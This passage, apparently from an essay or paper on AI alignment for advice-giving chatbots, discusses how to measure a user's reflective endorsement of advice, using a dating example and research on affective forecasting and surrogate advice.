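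Better forecasts would still differ from reflective endorsement, which *Constructive Alignment* defines as how far a person, with the preferences she has at some later time T, would support the whole course of events or prefer a revised version of it. Measuring this requires deciding which parts of the course of events are open to revision. The woman might be glad that she asked the man directly but wish she had done it sooner, or wish she had never met him. The choice of T also matters, because her view after a week may differ from her view after a year.

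Asking a user in advance what she would endorse on reflection requires her to predict what she will think later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues argue that people refine and sometimes reconstruct their preferences as they experience the consequences of advice, so some of the preferences she is asked to predict may not exist yet. This limits the method even when the assistant is honest and the user forecasts her feelings well. Waiting until she has experienced the consequences is also risky, because the assistant may have helped shape the preferences she has by then.

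A developer can reduce the first problem by having the chatbot ask what the user wants before it gives its opinion. The chatbot could say, "If I think he may be losing interest, do you want me to tell you?" The woman can answer without knowing what the chatbot thinks, so a comforting claim can't influence her. Her answer shows what kind of advice she wants, but not which advice is correct.

Other people's experience may be a better basis for these forecasts than imagination. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Women who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man predicted more accurately than those who had seen his profile and photograph. A developer could follow up with a few hundred people who had waited or asked in similar situations, then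 show raters how those people felt six months later. The raters would still be forecasting for someone else, but with evidence that didn't come from the chatbot.
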